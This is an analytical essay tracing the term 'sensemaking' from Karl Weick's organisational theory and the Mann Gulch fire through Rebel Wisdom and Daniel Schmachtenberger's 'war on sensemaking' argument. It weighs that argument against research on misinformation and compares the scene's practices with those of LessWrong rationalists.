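# "Sensemaking" as a term for collective understanding, from the liminal web to AI

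## What the word means and who took it up

In the liminal web, "sensemaking" means forming a picture of the world, alone and with others, that is good enough to guide choices. Joe Lightfoot gave the liminal web its name in 2021, describing an online network of podcasters, writers and community builders concerned with civilisational crisis and cultural change. Its members took up the word "sensemaking" between about 2018 and 2022 because they had stopped trusting the usual sources of information.

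By then, academics in organisation studies, communication research and computing had already each given the word a technical meaning. Those meanings differ from one another about as much as they differ from the later one.

### Weick and the Mann Gulch fire

Karl Weick, an organisational theorist at the University of Michigan, developed the best-known academic version, starting with his 1969 book *The Social Psychology of Organizing*. Weick thought that much of the time people in organisations act first, often in circumstances that could mean several things, and afterwards settle on an account that makes what they did seem reasonable. This differs from the common picture, in which managers gather facts, decide and then act. *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) gave what became the usual definition: "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible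 images that rationalize what people are doing".

Looking back on his career in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, Weick (2020) describes sensemaking as a cycle. It begins with flux, the confused run of experience. People form hunches about it, put the hunches into words, and act on the words. Their actions change the flux, so they partly produce the situation they are trying to understand, and the cycle starts again. In Weick's example from intensive care, doctors who predict that an extremely premature baby will die may withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the death then seems to confirm it.

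Weick's 1995 book *Sensemaking in Organizations* lists seven properties of sensemaking. The one that matters most for the word's later history is that plausibility counts for more than accuracy. Weick calls "an obsession with accuracy" fruitless where events allow several interpretations. Someone in a fast-moving situation needs an account that colleagues will accept and that makes the next step possible, and usually cannot wait for the correct one.

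People can also die because they trust a plausible account, as in Weick's most famous case. On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, landed near Mann Gulch in Montana, where they met a ranger who had been fighting a fire alone for four hours. They expected a 10:00 fire, meaning one that a crew can surround by ten o'clock the next morning. According to Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, the men held on to this expectation while the evidence turned against it, because the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped to eat supper and one of the jumpers was taking photographs, which made the fire seem less serious.

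Then Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was 200 yards ahead of them. He turned the crew up a 76 per cent slope and shouted at them to drop their tools. Thirty-foot flames were soon coming up behind them at 610 feet a minute. Dodge lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and ordered the crew to lie down where it had burned, since the main fire would have no fuel there, but nobody obeyed. He survived by lying in the ashes. Two others escaped through a crevice in the ridge, and thirteen men died.

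Weick attributes the crew's failure to a loss of understanding rather than a bad choice among known options. Their first account of the fire had failed, and they could not form another because the noise was deafening, smoke hid different things from different men, the crew had spread out along the hillside, and few of them knew one another or their foreman well. Even the sensible order to drop their tools did damage, because without tools the men had to question whether they were still firefighters. Weick calls such a moment a "cosmology episode", in which people lose both their sense of what is happening and the means to recover it.

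Weick did no fieldwork but reanalysed *Young Men and Fire*, the 1992 book by Norman Maclean, who began collecting documents 27 years after the disaster, when Dodge was long dead. Weick defends the material by citing Maclean's range of sources, which included interviews with the two other survivors, physical traces on the hillside, archives and mathematical models of how fire spreads. These are good evidence of where the men ran and how fast the flames moved, but much weaker evidence of what the thirteen who died believed in their last minutes, which is the subject of Weick's theory.

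*Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a post on a blog about academic writing, raises a related concern. Weick's work on wildland firefighters has had enormous influence on organisation theory and practice, so it matters whether his empirical analyses are right. Some of his readers reply that he only means to get people to think. That may be an adequate defence of a metaphor, but hardly of advice on how to run a fire crew. Mann Gulch is best treated as a vivid illustration of the theory, and the evidence for the theory still has to come from elsewhere.

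### Dervin and PARC

Brenda Dervin, a communication scholar at Ohio State University, arrived at the word separately and usually wrote it with a hyphen. In *From the Mind's Eye of the 'User'* (1992), she dates the approach to 1972. Its central image is of a person moving through life who is stopped by a gap, some question or confusion, and has to build a bridge across it before going on. *An Overview of Sense-Making Research* (Dervin, 1983) describes interviews in which a researcher takes someone, such as a blood donor or a chemotherapy patient, through an event and asks what they needed to find out at each step. Dervin objected to treating information as something experts transmit to everyone else. She wanted people to practise "circling reality", or collecting observations from many positions to get a steadier view. This is closer to what the liminal web later hoped to do than anything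 in Weick.

The word acquired a more mechanical sense at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) defines it as searching for a representation of a body of data, and encoding the data in it, to answer questions specific to a task. The paper's main example is a Xerox team that had to design one training course covering 21 laser printers. The team drew up a template for describing a printer, kept finding facts that did not fit, and went through four versions before a computer could usefully compare the machines. Extracting and encoding the data took more than 75 per cent of the time from the start of the project to the final course outline. Here, at least, one template is clearly better than another if it lets the team finish sooner or produce a better course.

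### From describing to judging

The liminal web changed the purpose of the word. Weick uses it mostly to describe. Researchers in his tradition ask what account a group held and how its members came to hold it, and they can usefully ask this about a boardroom or a cult. Weick admires Scott Snook's study of two F-15 pilots who shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook stopped asking why the pilots decided to fire and asked instead what they thought they were seeing. He was disturbed to conclude that he might have made the same mistake.

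People in the liminal web use the word as a term of evaluation. For them sensemaking is a skill that people have in different degrees and can practise, and that a whole society can lose. They describe it as broken or under attack. For example, a conspiracy theory that thousands of people share and act on is rather successful sensemaking in Weick's vocabulary, but people in the liminal web would call it sensemaking gone wrong.

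Weick also thinks people can do sensemaking badly. He writes of "deficient sensemaking" and of its collapse, and he recommends ways for groups to guard against both. In 2020 he was still praising wildland crews who post lookouts on a fire they think they understand and also mark out at least two escape routes in case they don't. But in the Mann Gulch case, the crew loses its ability to hold any common account at all, while the liminal web worries at least as much about common accounts that hold up very well and are false. This brings back the concern with accuracy that Weick had played down. It also means that anyone who calls a society's sensemaking broken needs to give some explanation of what the working kind would look like and how to recognise it, which Weick did not have to do.

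Nobody seems to have documented how the term passed from Weick to the liminal web, if it did. It may have come through management consulting. *The Sense-Making Web*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong that tries to explain the scene to outsiders, mentions David Snowden's Cynefin framework, which sorts situations by how predictable they are and which Snowden presents as a sense-making framework. But this route is a guess, and the term could just as easily have come from the ordinary English phrase "make sense of". Rebel Wisdom, the media company at the centre of the scene, writes on its *about us* page that "we can no longer trust the traditional media to make sense of the world".

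### Rebel Wisdom and its circle

David Fuller and Alexander Beiner founded Rebel Wisdom in late 2017 and launched it in 2018, according to Erik Haines's profile on the P2P Foundation's *Rebel Wisdom* page. Fuller had spent ten years at Channel 4 News in Britain as a reporter, producer and director, and had made documentaries for Channel 4 and the BBC. Beiner was a writer and meditation teacher who helped organise a large conference on psychedelics. Their company made YouTube documentaries and long conversations, and ran live events. Haines says the founders used "sensemaking" to mean interpreting a fast-changing culture through a combination of cognitive science, contemplative practice, work with the body and unorthodox political analysis.

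Their early subject was Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist who became famous in those years. Haines traces a series of names back to the discussion around Peterson: the Intellectual Dark Web, then the meaning crisis, the sensemaking web and finally the liminal web. This sequence is a little too neat, since the meaning crisis is a diagnosis and the Intellectual Dark Web was a set of media personalities. But it usefully puts "sensemaking" in the middle, as a name people used for the scene before they had a better one.

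The person most closely associated with the word is Daniel Schmachtenberger, a speaker and writer on catastrophic risk. Rebel Wisdom filmed him in conversation with Jordan Hall, a technology entrepreneur formerly known as Jordan Greenhall, and Jamie Wheal, who writes about peak experience and human performance. They discussed what decentralised collective intelligence is and why sensemaking matters. Rebel Wisdom called the film by far its most popular members-only release before putting it on the public channel. Hall also belonged to the Game B circle, along with the podcast host Jim Rutt. The circle uses "Game A" to mean civilisation as it now runs, on competition, and "Game B" to mean the cooperative successor they hope to design. In 2020, Peter Limberg started The Stoa, a programme of live group video calls where people in the scene could meet.

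It helped that these people kept appearing on one another's shows, and the LessWrong post has a sensible explanation for this. A podcaster gains an audience by being a guest elsewhere, has a reason to be pleasant if he wants another invitation, and takes little risk in booking someone who has already done well on a similar show. The same incentives would also discourage hard questions, though the post does not say so. Several commenters on the post complained that they still had no idea what the sensemaking scene was.

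The vocabulary spread further after August 2019, when Rebel Wisdom released *The War on Sensemaking*, a long interview in which Schmachtenberger argued that most suppliers of public information have incentives to mislead. Sequels followed, and in 2021 the Consilience Project, a non-profit publication that Schmachtenberger helped to found, began publishing long articles on the same problem. Rebel Wisdom also ran an eight-week course, Sensemaking 101, which promised to develop participants' judgement, thinking, speaking and relating. Its guest faculty included Schmachtenberger and the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke.

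Lightfoot published his map of the scene in November 2021. Rebel Wisdom closed less than a year later. The newest episode in its podcast listing is a conversation with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist from 28 September 2022 (Rebel Wisdom, 2022). Fuller later returned to Other Life to discuss the decision to close and whether the unorthodox media world he had helped to build had exhausted itself.

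### Why "liminal"

Others had tried to map the network before Lightfoot. Second Renaissance's *State of Sensemaking Report 2020* (2020) found that the network's members shared a leaning towards collective action and a habit of seeing the world as an interconnected whole. Judged by the first trait, Joe Rogan's podcast arguably fell outside the network.

Lightfoot's test was looser. In his opening lines, which a systems-thinking blog reposted under the heading *updated*, he writes that he seems to have "unofficially joined a subculture" without hard edges. He says you can tell you have joined it when at least thirty per cent of the intellectual media you consume comes from there. He chose "liminal", which describes a position at or on both sides of a threshold, because he thought everyone involved was helping a new culture be born while tending an old one as it died. Second Renaissance, a website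 that catalogues the scene from within, quotes his image of midwives who also work in a hospice.

*The Liminal Web*, an essay on the same website's forum, adds further thresholds, including the one between online and physical life. The essay, posted under the username JonahW, places the scene's emergence between 2015 and 2020 and connects it to the arrival of good, cheap video calling and then to the COVID lockdowns. That explanation fits The Stoa well but cannot account for Rebel Wisdom, which had been running for about two years before the first lockdown.

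The name came from within the scene, and people in the scene were among the first to dispute it. The blogger who reposted Lightfoot's opening found much on his list shallow or insincere and some of it dangerous, but conceded that jealousy might be part of this reaction. The notes to a podcast episode called *What Good Is Conversation?*, with Jonathan Rowson, Bonnitta Roy and three other regulars of the scene, refer to the "so-called" liminal web and treat the sorting of its members into groups as well-meaning but dubious. JonahW thinks that the scene attracts people who have felt like outsiders for most of their lives and are wary of belonging to anything. Limberg, Lightfoot and others eventually held a death ritual for the liminal web, hoping that it would live on as something to argue about. Lightfoot updated the map in April 2023, according to Second Renaissance's catalogue entry for it,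 *The Liminal Web*.

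## Why shared understanding was said to be failing

The scene's main argument for its own importance comes from *War on Sensemaking*, an interview with Schmachtenberger that Rebel Wisdom released in August 2019. He begins by saying that he had decided most news was propaganda and went looking for sources he could rely on across many subjects without checking everything himself. He hoped science would supply them, but he still had to ask who had paid for a study, how the researchers had done it and which data they had left out. So he set out to explain why reliable sources were so scarce.

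His explanation takes in caterpillars, the Crusades and Facebook, and he does not lay it out as a formal argument. It comes down to five premises:

1. Technology makes human choices more consequential, so errors cost more.
2. The most important issues exceed what any one mind can work out, so people must rely on others.
3. Wherever interests diverge, speakers gain by withholding or distorting information, and the cost falls on everyone, like pollution.
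4. Ideas survive because they are good at spreading, whether or not they are true.
5. Platforms that optimise for attention speed this up.

He concludes that distortion is structural. Catching individual liars will not end it, and a full repair needs incentives that no longer reward it.

Schmachtenberger points to the growing number of people, each able to do more damage than before, rather than to a decline in honesty. Armies have always deceived one another, he notes, mentioning Sun Tzu. He compares people's position now to "running increasingly fast through the woods increasingly blind". His example for premise 2 is the radiation that leaked from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Anybody could measure it with a Geiger counter, but hardly anyone does, and a reading would not show where currents will carry the radiation. So people have to believe the Japanese government, the company that ran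 the plant, or a conspiracy site that earns money from alarm.

Schmachtenberger's argument depends mostly on the premise that people often gain by distorting or withholding information. A company wants customers to think its product is the best whether or not it is, and it employs people to study how they choose. Well-meaning people distort information too, for instance when they endorse a friend's bad book. A cancer laboratory may keep a breakthrough secret because its investors need a patent, and two intelligence agencies may mislead each other because they compete for the same budget. Schmachtenberger uses "information ecology" for all the sources from which people learn about the world, from advertisers and governments to neighbours. He treats distortion as pollution of that ecology, because the person responsible benefits while everyone else bears the harm.

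For premise 4 he borrows Richard Dawkins's idea of the meme, a piece of culture that copies itself from mind to mind. In his example, versions of Christianity that told believers to convert their neighbours and threatened doubters with hell spread further than versions that told them to be quiet and contemplate. He uses this to explain how a religion of forgiveness ended up with the Inquisition. He admits that he does not know the history well enough to say that this happened, so he offers it as an illustration of what could happen, and he gives no evidence for the premise.

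Premise 5 is more familiar. A site that sells advertising needs people to stay, so it tracks what they click on and shows them more of whatever keeps them there. Short, alarming material does this well, so the site makes its users more extreme, although nobody at the company intended this.

Schmachtenberger's remedy is a "post game theoretic world". The phrase is loose, since game theory covers cooperation as well as conflict, but he seems to mean a society that rewards honesty. He says that capitalism, communism, socialism and fascism have all rewarded disinformation and that their replacement will have to be new, but he does not describe its institutions.

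The argument has a gap even if every premise is true. Premises 3 to 5 describe forces that push information away from the truth, but no premise covers the forces that push it back, such as rival reporters, replication, courts and the wish to keep a good reputation. A society's understanding fails only if the distorting forces are stronger than the correcting ones.

### Truthful, true and representative

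The talk's most useful idea is a set of three tests for a message. A message is truthful if the speaker believes it, true if it matches reality, and representative if it does not mislead about the whole. An honest mistake passes the first test but fails the second. A message can also pass the first two and fail the third.

Schmachtenberger's example is drug research. A company can patent a synthetic molecule but not, he says, a natural one, so most of the money for trials goes to synthetic molecules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 patentable molecules and 100 unpatentable ones, and that ten in each group work. Companies test 90 of the first group and ten of the second. If the trials are accurate and the companies publish them all, readers will learn of about nine patentable molecules that work and about one unpatentable one. They may conclude that patentable molecules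 are nine times as likely to work, even though both groups are equally likely to work.

Readers can avoid this mistake if they know how many molecules the companies tested in each group, since the success rate is one in ten in both groups. The example also gives no reason to think that any particular herb works. Public money fills some of the gap, and the results can be discouraging. In *Ginkgo biloba for Prevention of Dementia*, DeKosky, Williamson and colleagues (2008) gave about 3,000 older Americans either ginkgo or a placebo and found that ginkgo did not prevent dementia.

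Schmachtenberger's later publication, the Consilience Project, developed the third test in its essay *How to Mislead with Facts* (2022), which lists three ways to mislead people with verified facts. A writer can leave out context, such as a study's margin of error, pick only the facts that suit one side, or present the facts as "frightening" or "groundbreaking" so that readers never consider another interpretation. Fact-checkers usually check only whether a claim is accurate, so they miss all three. The project adds that fact-checking can make matters worse, because certifying a fact makes it more effective for misleading people. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how often it happens.

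The proposed remedy is for readers to check the fact, learn the limits of the method behind it, gather the "full inventory" of related knowledge and then look at the result from several political viewpoints. Premise 2 implies that nobody can do this for more than a handful of questions.

### Real and simulated thinking

Jordan Hall's distinction between real and simulated thinking explains how premise 4 works inside one person's head. The term "simulated thinking" comes from Hall's essay *On Thinking and Simulated Thinking*, according to an anonymous web page, Exploriter's *simulated thinking*. Hall also discussed the distinction in the first seven minutes of an August episode of The Jim Rutt Show (2019), released the same month as the film.

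In Schmachtenberger's paraphrase, people are simulating thought when they listen to a conversation for a chance to repeat something they heard elsewhere. They accept or reject a new idea according to whether it came from Fox or CNN, and pass on what they accept. Real thinking means trying to make sense of something in a new way. On the podcast Future Thinkers, Hall similarly says that people who treat everything from one channel as true and everything from its rival as false have given their sensemaking authority to a third party.

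Most people will recognise the habit in others, but the distinction fits badly with premise 2. If the issues are too large for any one mind, then almost everything a sensible person believes about viruses or the climate comes from other people. Schmachtenberger says that most people who believe fervently in man-made climate change have never looked closely at the primary data, and that their belief is not so different from a fundamentalist's. He is right that people are often more certain than their own knowledge warrants. But someone who trusts climate scientists because many rival teams have checked one another's work has a good reason for the belief, and the fundamentalist may not. The important question is whether people have good grounds for choosing whom to trust, and the word "simulated" does not help answer it.

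### The written version

In the talk, the main problem is that speakers have reasons to mislead. In an essay written about a year into the COVID pandemic, the Consilience Project puts more of the blame on complexity, so that understanding could fail even if everyone were honest. The essay uses the philosopher Timothy Morton's word "hyperobjects" for things such as climate change that are too large and tangled for anyone to explain or predict exactly. Fishermen used to know the sea by working on it. Now they also depend on what only specialists can see, through acidity readings and temperature models. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, even the specialists could not say what the long-term damage would be.

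According to the project, when the science is unsettled but the public needs an answer, the media present a single expert view. Others then win an audience by pointing out, often correctly, that the science is less settled than the media suggest. Some of the public fall into "epistemic hubris", the belief that the answer is clear and only fools dispute it, and others into "epistemic nihilism", the feeling that nobody can know anything. The project recommends humility, by which it means holding beliefs firmly enough to act on while expecting to revise them.

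In another essay, from 2021, the Consilience Project argues that a democracy needs millions of voters to understand the world. An absolute monarchy can get by if only the king and his advisers do. The essay calls the American public sphere "profoundly broken", which implies that it once worked, and points to the founders of the United States and the scholars who wrote to one another across Europe. But these were small educated circles, and American newspapers of the 1790s were openly partisan and often vicious. The essay gives no measure by which the public of 2021 does worse than the public of 1950 or 1800.

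The Consilience Project also tried to act on the talk's conclusion. In *War on Sensemaking V*, Schmachtenberger presented the project as a way to repair the problem, and its rules remove many of the incentives he had complained about. *About the Project* promises no advertising, no paywall, no sale of readers' data and no money from donors who want to influence the content. Articles carry no author's name, so that writers cannot build a personal following, but this also means readers cannot check a writer's record. The project no longer publishes regularly.

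Rebel Wisdom had a commercial incentive of its own. Its description of the fifth film calls the loss of sensemaking "an existential problem" and then advertises a sensemaking course that starts in a week. Premise 3 applies to people who sell such courses as much as to anyone else, though this does not make the argument wrong.

### How the premises hold up

Schmachtenberger supports his distrust of science by saying that "something like 50%" of articles in leading journals such as *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, turn out within five years to be mostly inaccurate.

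Probably the best-known check of this kind was published in *JAMA* itself. In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, John Ioannidis (2005) examined 49 clinical studies that had each been cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 had reported that a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven of the 45, found weaker effects for another seven and confirmed 20. Nobody had properly retested the remaining eleven. Later research had therefore contradicted or weakened 14 findings, which is 31 per cent of the 45, or 41 per cent of the 34 that had been retested. Only half of those 14 were contradicted outright, and a weaker effect on retesting does not in itself make a finding "mostly inaccurate".

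These were famous papers, so the figures may not hold for ordinary ones. Later studies contradicted or found weaker effects than five of the six studies without random assignment, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials, so a reader who knows to look for randomisation can do much better than the average. The coin is also a bad comparison because most candidate treatments do not work, so a journal whose reported successes held up half the time would still be far better than guessing. Schmachtenberger's claim was presumably truthful by his own tests, but it was not true.

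Premise 3 is harder to check by counting, but economists have a standard model of it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) describes a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who must act on what the sender says. The sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot check it, so economists call this "cheap talk". Schmachtenberger does not cite the model, and its application to his premise is this report's own.

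Let the fact be a number *x* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver chooses an action *a* and loses (*a* − *x*)², so the receiver wants *a* to equal *x*. The sender loses (*a* − *x* − *b*)², so the sender wants *a* to equal *x* + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias. Both know *b*. The sender might be a financial adviser who wants a client to invest a little more than is good for the client.

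When *b* = 0.1, the sender cannot credibly report *x* itself. If the receiver believed the report, the sender would add 0.1 to it, the receiver would learn to subtract 0.1, and the sender would add more. But the sender can credibly say whether *x* is below or above 0.3. A receiver who hears "below" picks the middle of that range, 0.15, and one who hears "above" picks 0.65. When *x* is exactly 0.3, the sender wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. The sender prefers to say "below" for any lower *x* and "above" for any higher *x*, so has no reason to lie. No finer message is credible at this bias. In general, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2*b*. It reaches zero when *b* is 0.25, and at that bias or higher the sender can convey nothing credible.

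So partial conflict makes information less precise without destroying it. At *b* = 0.1, that one crude message still cuts the receiver's average squared error by 63 per cent. Schmachtenberger is right that misaligned interests degrade what people tell each other, but he concludes too quickly that little in such an environment can be trusted. Unlike the model's receiver, real listeners often do not know the speaker's bias, but they can compare several speakers, check some claims and remember who misled them last time.

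Premise 4 has some support. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The Spread of True and False News Online*, followed about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter and found that people were 70 per cent more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. But they studied only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, which excludes most accurate news that nobody disputes.

The evidence for premise 5 is more mixed. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which is consistent with the premise. But they saw more material from untrustworthy sources, and their political knowledge and hostility to the other party did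 not measurably change. The experiment could not measure how ranked feeds had already affected the politicians and newspapers that write for them, and that effect may be larger.

Several researchers doubt that misinformation is common enough to cause the harm people fear. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Fake News Problem at the Scale of the Information Ecosystem*, estimated that fake news made up 0.15 per cent of the media Americans consumed each day. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting Misinformation or Fighting for Information?*, ran simulations with false news this rare and found that getting people to accept slightly more reliable news would leave them better informed overall than stopping them from believing false news altogether.

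The best reply is *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2024) by Allen, Watts and Rand, two of whom also worked on the 0.15 per cent figure. The paper combined experiments on how headlines change people's willingness to be vaccinated with data on how many Facebook users saw each one. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were persuasive, but few people saw them. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered people's intention to be vaccinated by about 2.3 percentage points, an estimated 46 times as much as the flagged stories did. One of the most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccination. The report was accurate, but its headline gave no sense that millions of people had been vaccinated without harm.

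This is Schmachtenberger's third test, and it explains much of the disagreement. The sceptics mostly count false stories from unreliable sites, and they have good evidence that these are rare. They have shown much less about accurate stories that mislead, which are far harder to count. A single study of one vaccine on one platform is not enough to establish how much harm such stories do in general.

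The sceptics' simulation is still a problem for the talk. If people lose more by rejecting reliable news than by believing false news, telling a large audience that "the things called news are mostly propaganda" may do harm. Crawford and Sobel's model shows a similar risk. However small the bias, there is always one stable outcome in which the receiver ignores everything the sender says, so the sender has no reason to say anything informative.

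## Its methods beside those of the rationalists

Schmachtenberger advises people to begin with themselves and a few others, well before anyone redesigns society. The scene calls the personal part "sovereignty", meaning a person's capacity to perceive, judge and choose without leaving the judgement to others. People are supposed to build it by watching their own reactions, questioning their sources and taking on uncomfortable challenges. For example, a reader angered by a headline would try to notice the anger before deciding whether the story is true.

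The next step is a small group whose members promise not to lie to one another or withhold anything that matters. If information degrades because of conflicting interests, a group without them should be able to pool everything its members know. Members could then rely on one another for whatever is too much to check alone.

Chris Leong's 2021 LessWrong post, *The Sense-Making Web*, lists the scene's practices. They include mindfulness and "circling", in which people sit together and say aloud what they are feeling and noticing as it happens. Leong also lists acceptance, which means facing the truth without fear, and "shadow-work", or asking whether one's darker emotions and desires have anything to teach. The scene also relied on long recorded conversations that did not have to fit between advertising breaks.

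The rationalists, the community around LessWrong that studies how to reason and decide better, started from more explicit tools such as logic, decision theory and the study of cognitive biases. But Leong concedes that meditation and circling had by then entered mainstream rationality too, so meditation doesn't distinguish the two groups. They differ more in how they handle disputed claims.

### Where the vocabularies meet

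Twelve years before Schmachtenberger's talk, the rationalists had an idea similar to his "representative" test, which requires that a message not mislead about the whole. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, considers a clever arguer who states only true facts but picks the ones that suit his side. Yudkowsky advises treating the arguer's selection as evidence, along with the facts themselves.

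For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the second, fifth and ninth tosses were heads. At face value, three heads make the heads-heavy coin 2³ = 8 times as likely as the other. But if the speaker reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven tosses were tails, and the tails-heavy coin is 2⁷/2³ = 16 times as likely. If the speaker always names exactly three heads, chosen at random, whenever there are at least three, the report favours the heads-heavy coin by only about 1.4 to 1.

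Schmachtenberger's test identifies what is wrong with such a report, but applying it seems to require knowing about all ten tosses. Yudkowsky's approach requires only a guess at how the speaker chooses what to mention. That makes it more useful in practice, since people often know a newspaper's habits but rarely have the full record.

Moloch is the rationalist counterpart to Schmachtenberger's "rivalrous" incentives, under which one party gains at another's expense. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the name from an Allen Ginsberg poem for *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, they all make $700. If one farmer then switches his off,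 he makes $999 while the rest make $699, and the others have the same reason to switch theirs off.

This is nearly the same as Schmachtenberger's account of polluted information, but the two writers propose different remedies. Schmachtenberger wants a society that no longer rewards the farmer who cheats, while Alexander doubts that human institutions can hold out forever and hopes for a benevolent superintelligence. The lake example requires neither remedy, since a $400 fine would be enough.

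Leong links the scene's word "coherence" to common knowledge. By coherence he means that people in a conversation share some beliefs about its purpose, above all that each of them holds part of the truth and that they are there to understand one another. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Real people rarely start from the same priors, but the theorem gives rationalists a reason to treat a lasting disagreement as a sign that somebody has missed something. Coherence does not push people toward agreement in this way, since Leong says that members may combine their beliefs in quite different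 ways and still have in common that they combined them. A group can also be coherent about something false, while common knowledge must be true.

The promise to withhold nothing resembles Crocker's rules, an internet convention that many rationalists adopted. A person who declares Crocker's rules gives everyone else permission to be blunt with them and takes responsibility for their own hurt feelings. Crocker's rules don't oblige anyone to disclose anything, whereas the scene's promise requires every member to open up and trust that the others have done so.

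### A mostly false speech

Rule Omega is the scene's norm for listening. It holds that every message contains some signal and some noise, and that the listener should look for the part that is true even when most of the message seems wrong. The rule applies only between people willing to deal with each other in good faith. The nearest rationalist idea is steelmanning, stating an opposing view at its strongest before answering it.

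Suppose a candidate for mayor tells a rally that crime has doubled, that the mayor has freed thousands of murderers, that the newspapers are hiding it, and that people on the east side wait an hour for the police to respond to an emergency call. The candidate promises to hire 200 officers to cut the wait to under twenty minutes. The hour-long wait is the only true claim about the present.

A listener using Rule Omega sets aside the claim about murderers and hears that the east side feels abandoned and has some reason to. This helps, because without the rule, opponents of the candidate would probably have dismissed the whole speech. But the rule gives no way to work out which part is true. A listener who already distrusts newspapers may decide that the true part is the claim of a cover-up.

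Someone steelmanning the speech would make the best case for the 200 officers. They might cite research on policing and the harm caused by slow responses, and leave out the invented crime figures. The policy then gets a fair hearing even though its advocate is a liar. But the improved argument may be one that nobody at the rally holds, so an opponent who defeats it may still not know why the crowd cheered.

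A forecaster would turn the promise into a question with a definite answer: if the city hires 200 officers by 1 January, will dispatch records show a median wait of under twenty minutes on the east side over the next twelve months? Suppose the candidate's adviser puts the probability at 90 per cent and a critic puts it at 40 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If the wait falls below twenty minutes, the adviser scores 0.01 and the critic 0.36. If it does not, they score 0.81 and 0.16. If the city does not hire the officers, neither forecast is scored.

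The Brier score also rewards honesty. An adviser who privately believes 70 per cent expects a score of 0.21 from saying so and a worse score, 0.25, from claiming 90. This is a small example of the incentive Schmachtenberger asks for, to say what one believes. But it works only on people who care about their score, and the candidate cares about votes. Forecasting also doesn't help with the complaint that city hall has abandoned the east side, which no dispatch record can settle. A call to the prison service could settle the point about the murderers.

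### How LessWrong received the scene

Leong thought rationalists could learn from the scene, which he believed drew better lessons from spirituality. He also thought it understood narrative better, because its members asked what made a story feel compelling while people on LessWrong asked how a view could be reasonable. He liked the long videos, which allowed more back and forth than a comment thread, and he expected the scene to help end the culture wars. He also hoped for "emergence", meaning that a group would produce an idea no member could have reached alone. He compared the process to simulated annealing, a search method that makes large random jumps early on and smaller ones later. Simulated annealing also needs a formula that scores each candidate answer, and Leong does not say what plays that part in a conversation.

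The scene's theories of development worry Leong a little more. These sort people and civilisations into levels that must be passed through in order. He admits that such models are vague and oversimplify history, but says they work well for getting people to consider more sides of an issue. He offers no evidence for this beyond his own impression.

One baffled commenter said that Leong had not defined the scene "even vaguely", and another advised starting from examples, as one might introduce rationalists as fans of Yudkowsky's essays. Someone replied "What use is that?" to the suggestion that the definition would make sense to people already in the scene.

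The sharpest exchange was about Leong's claim that sensemakers had a stronger understanding of local community. A commenter found this odd for an online scene that the pandemic had pushed onto podcasts, and noted that nobody in Jordan Hall's series on the future of governance seemed to have described experience of local government. He suggested looking at student self-government, or at Wikidata, where he helped with governance. He added that money from effective altruism, a movement close to the rationalists that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had helped bring approval voting to Fargo and St. Louis. Leong answered that many of the scene's leading figures wanted to move towards local community, although most of their projects "haven't really spun up yet". The commenter was more persuasive on this point, since intending to build local communities is weak evidence of understanding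 them.

Leong later became much less sure of the scene. In a comment on an essay that urged effective altruists to take the metacrisis seriously, he wrote that he still saw many fruitful ideas in the scene but was not convinced it had the tools to identify them. Rule Omega has the same gap, which matters more for a scene that prides itself on being open to strange ideas.

### Whether the methods catch mistakes

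Experiments have partly tested some of these methods. Chang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each year of a four-year forecasting tournament. On the sensemakers' side, Hafenbrack, Kinias and Barsade found in *Debiasing the Mind Through Meditation* (2014) that a short mindfulness exercise made people less inclined to keep putting money into a losing investment. The forecasting study is more relevant here because it measured whether people were right about the world.

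The promise to withhold nothing does not ensure that a group's members share what they know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four students information about candidates for student president. When the facts favouring the best candidate were scattered among the members, the groups tended to discuss what they all knew already and to choose someone worse, even though nobody had a motive to hide anything. Besides honesty, a group needs some routine for asking what each member knows that the others don't.

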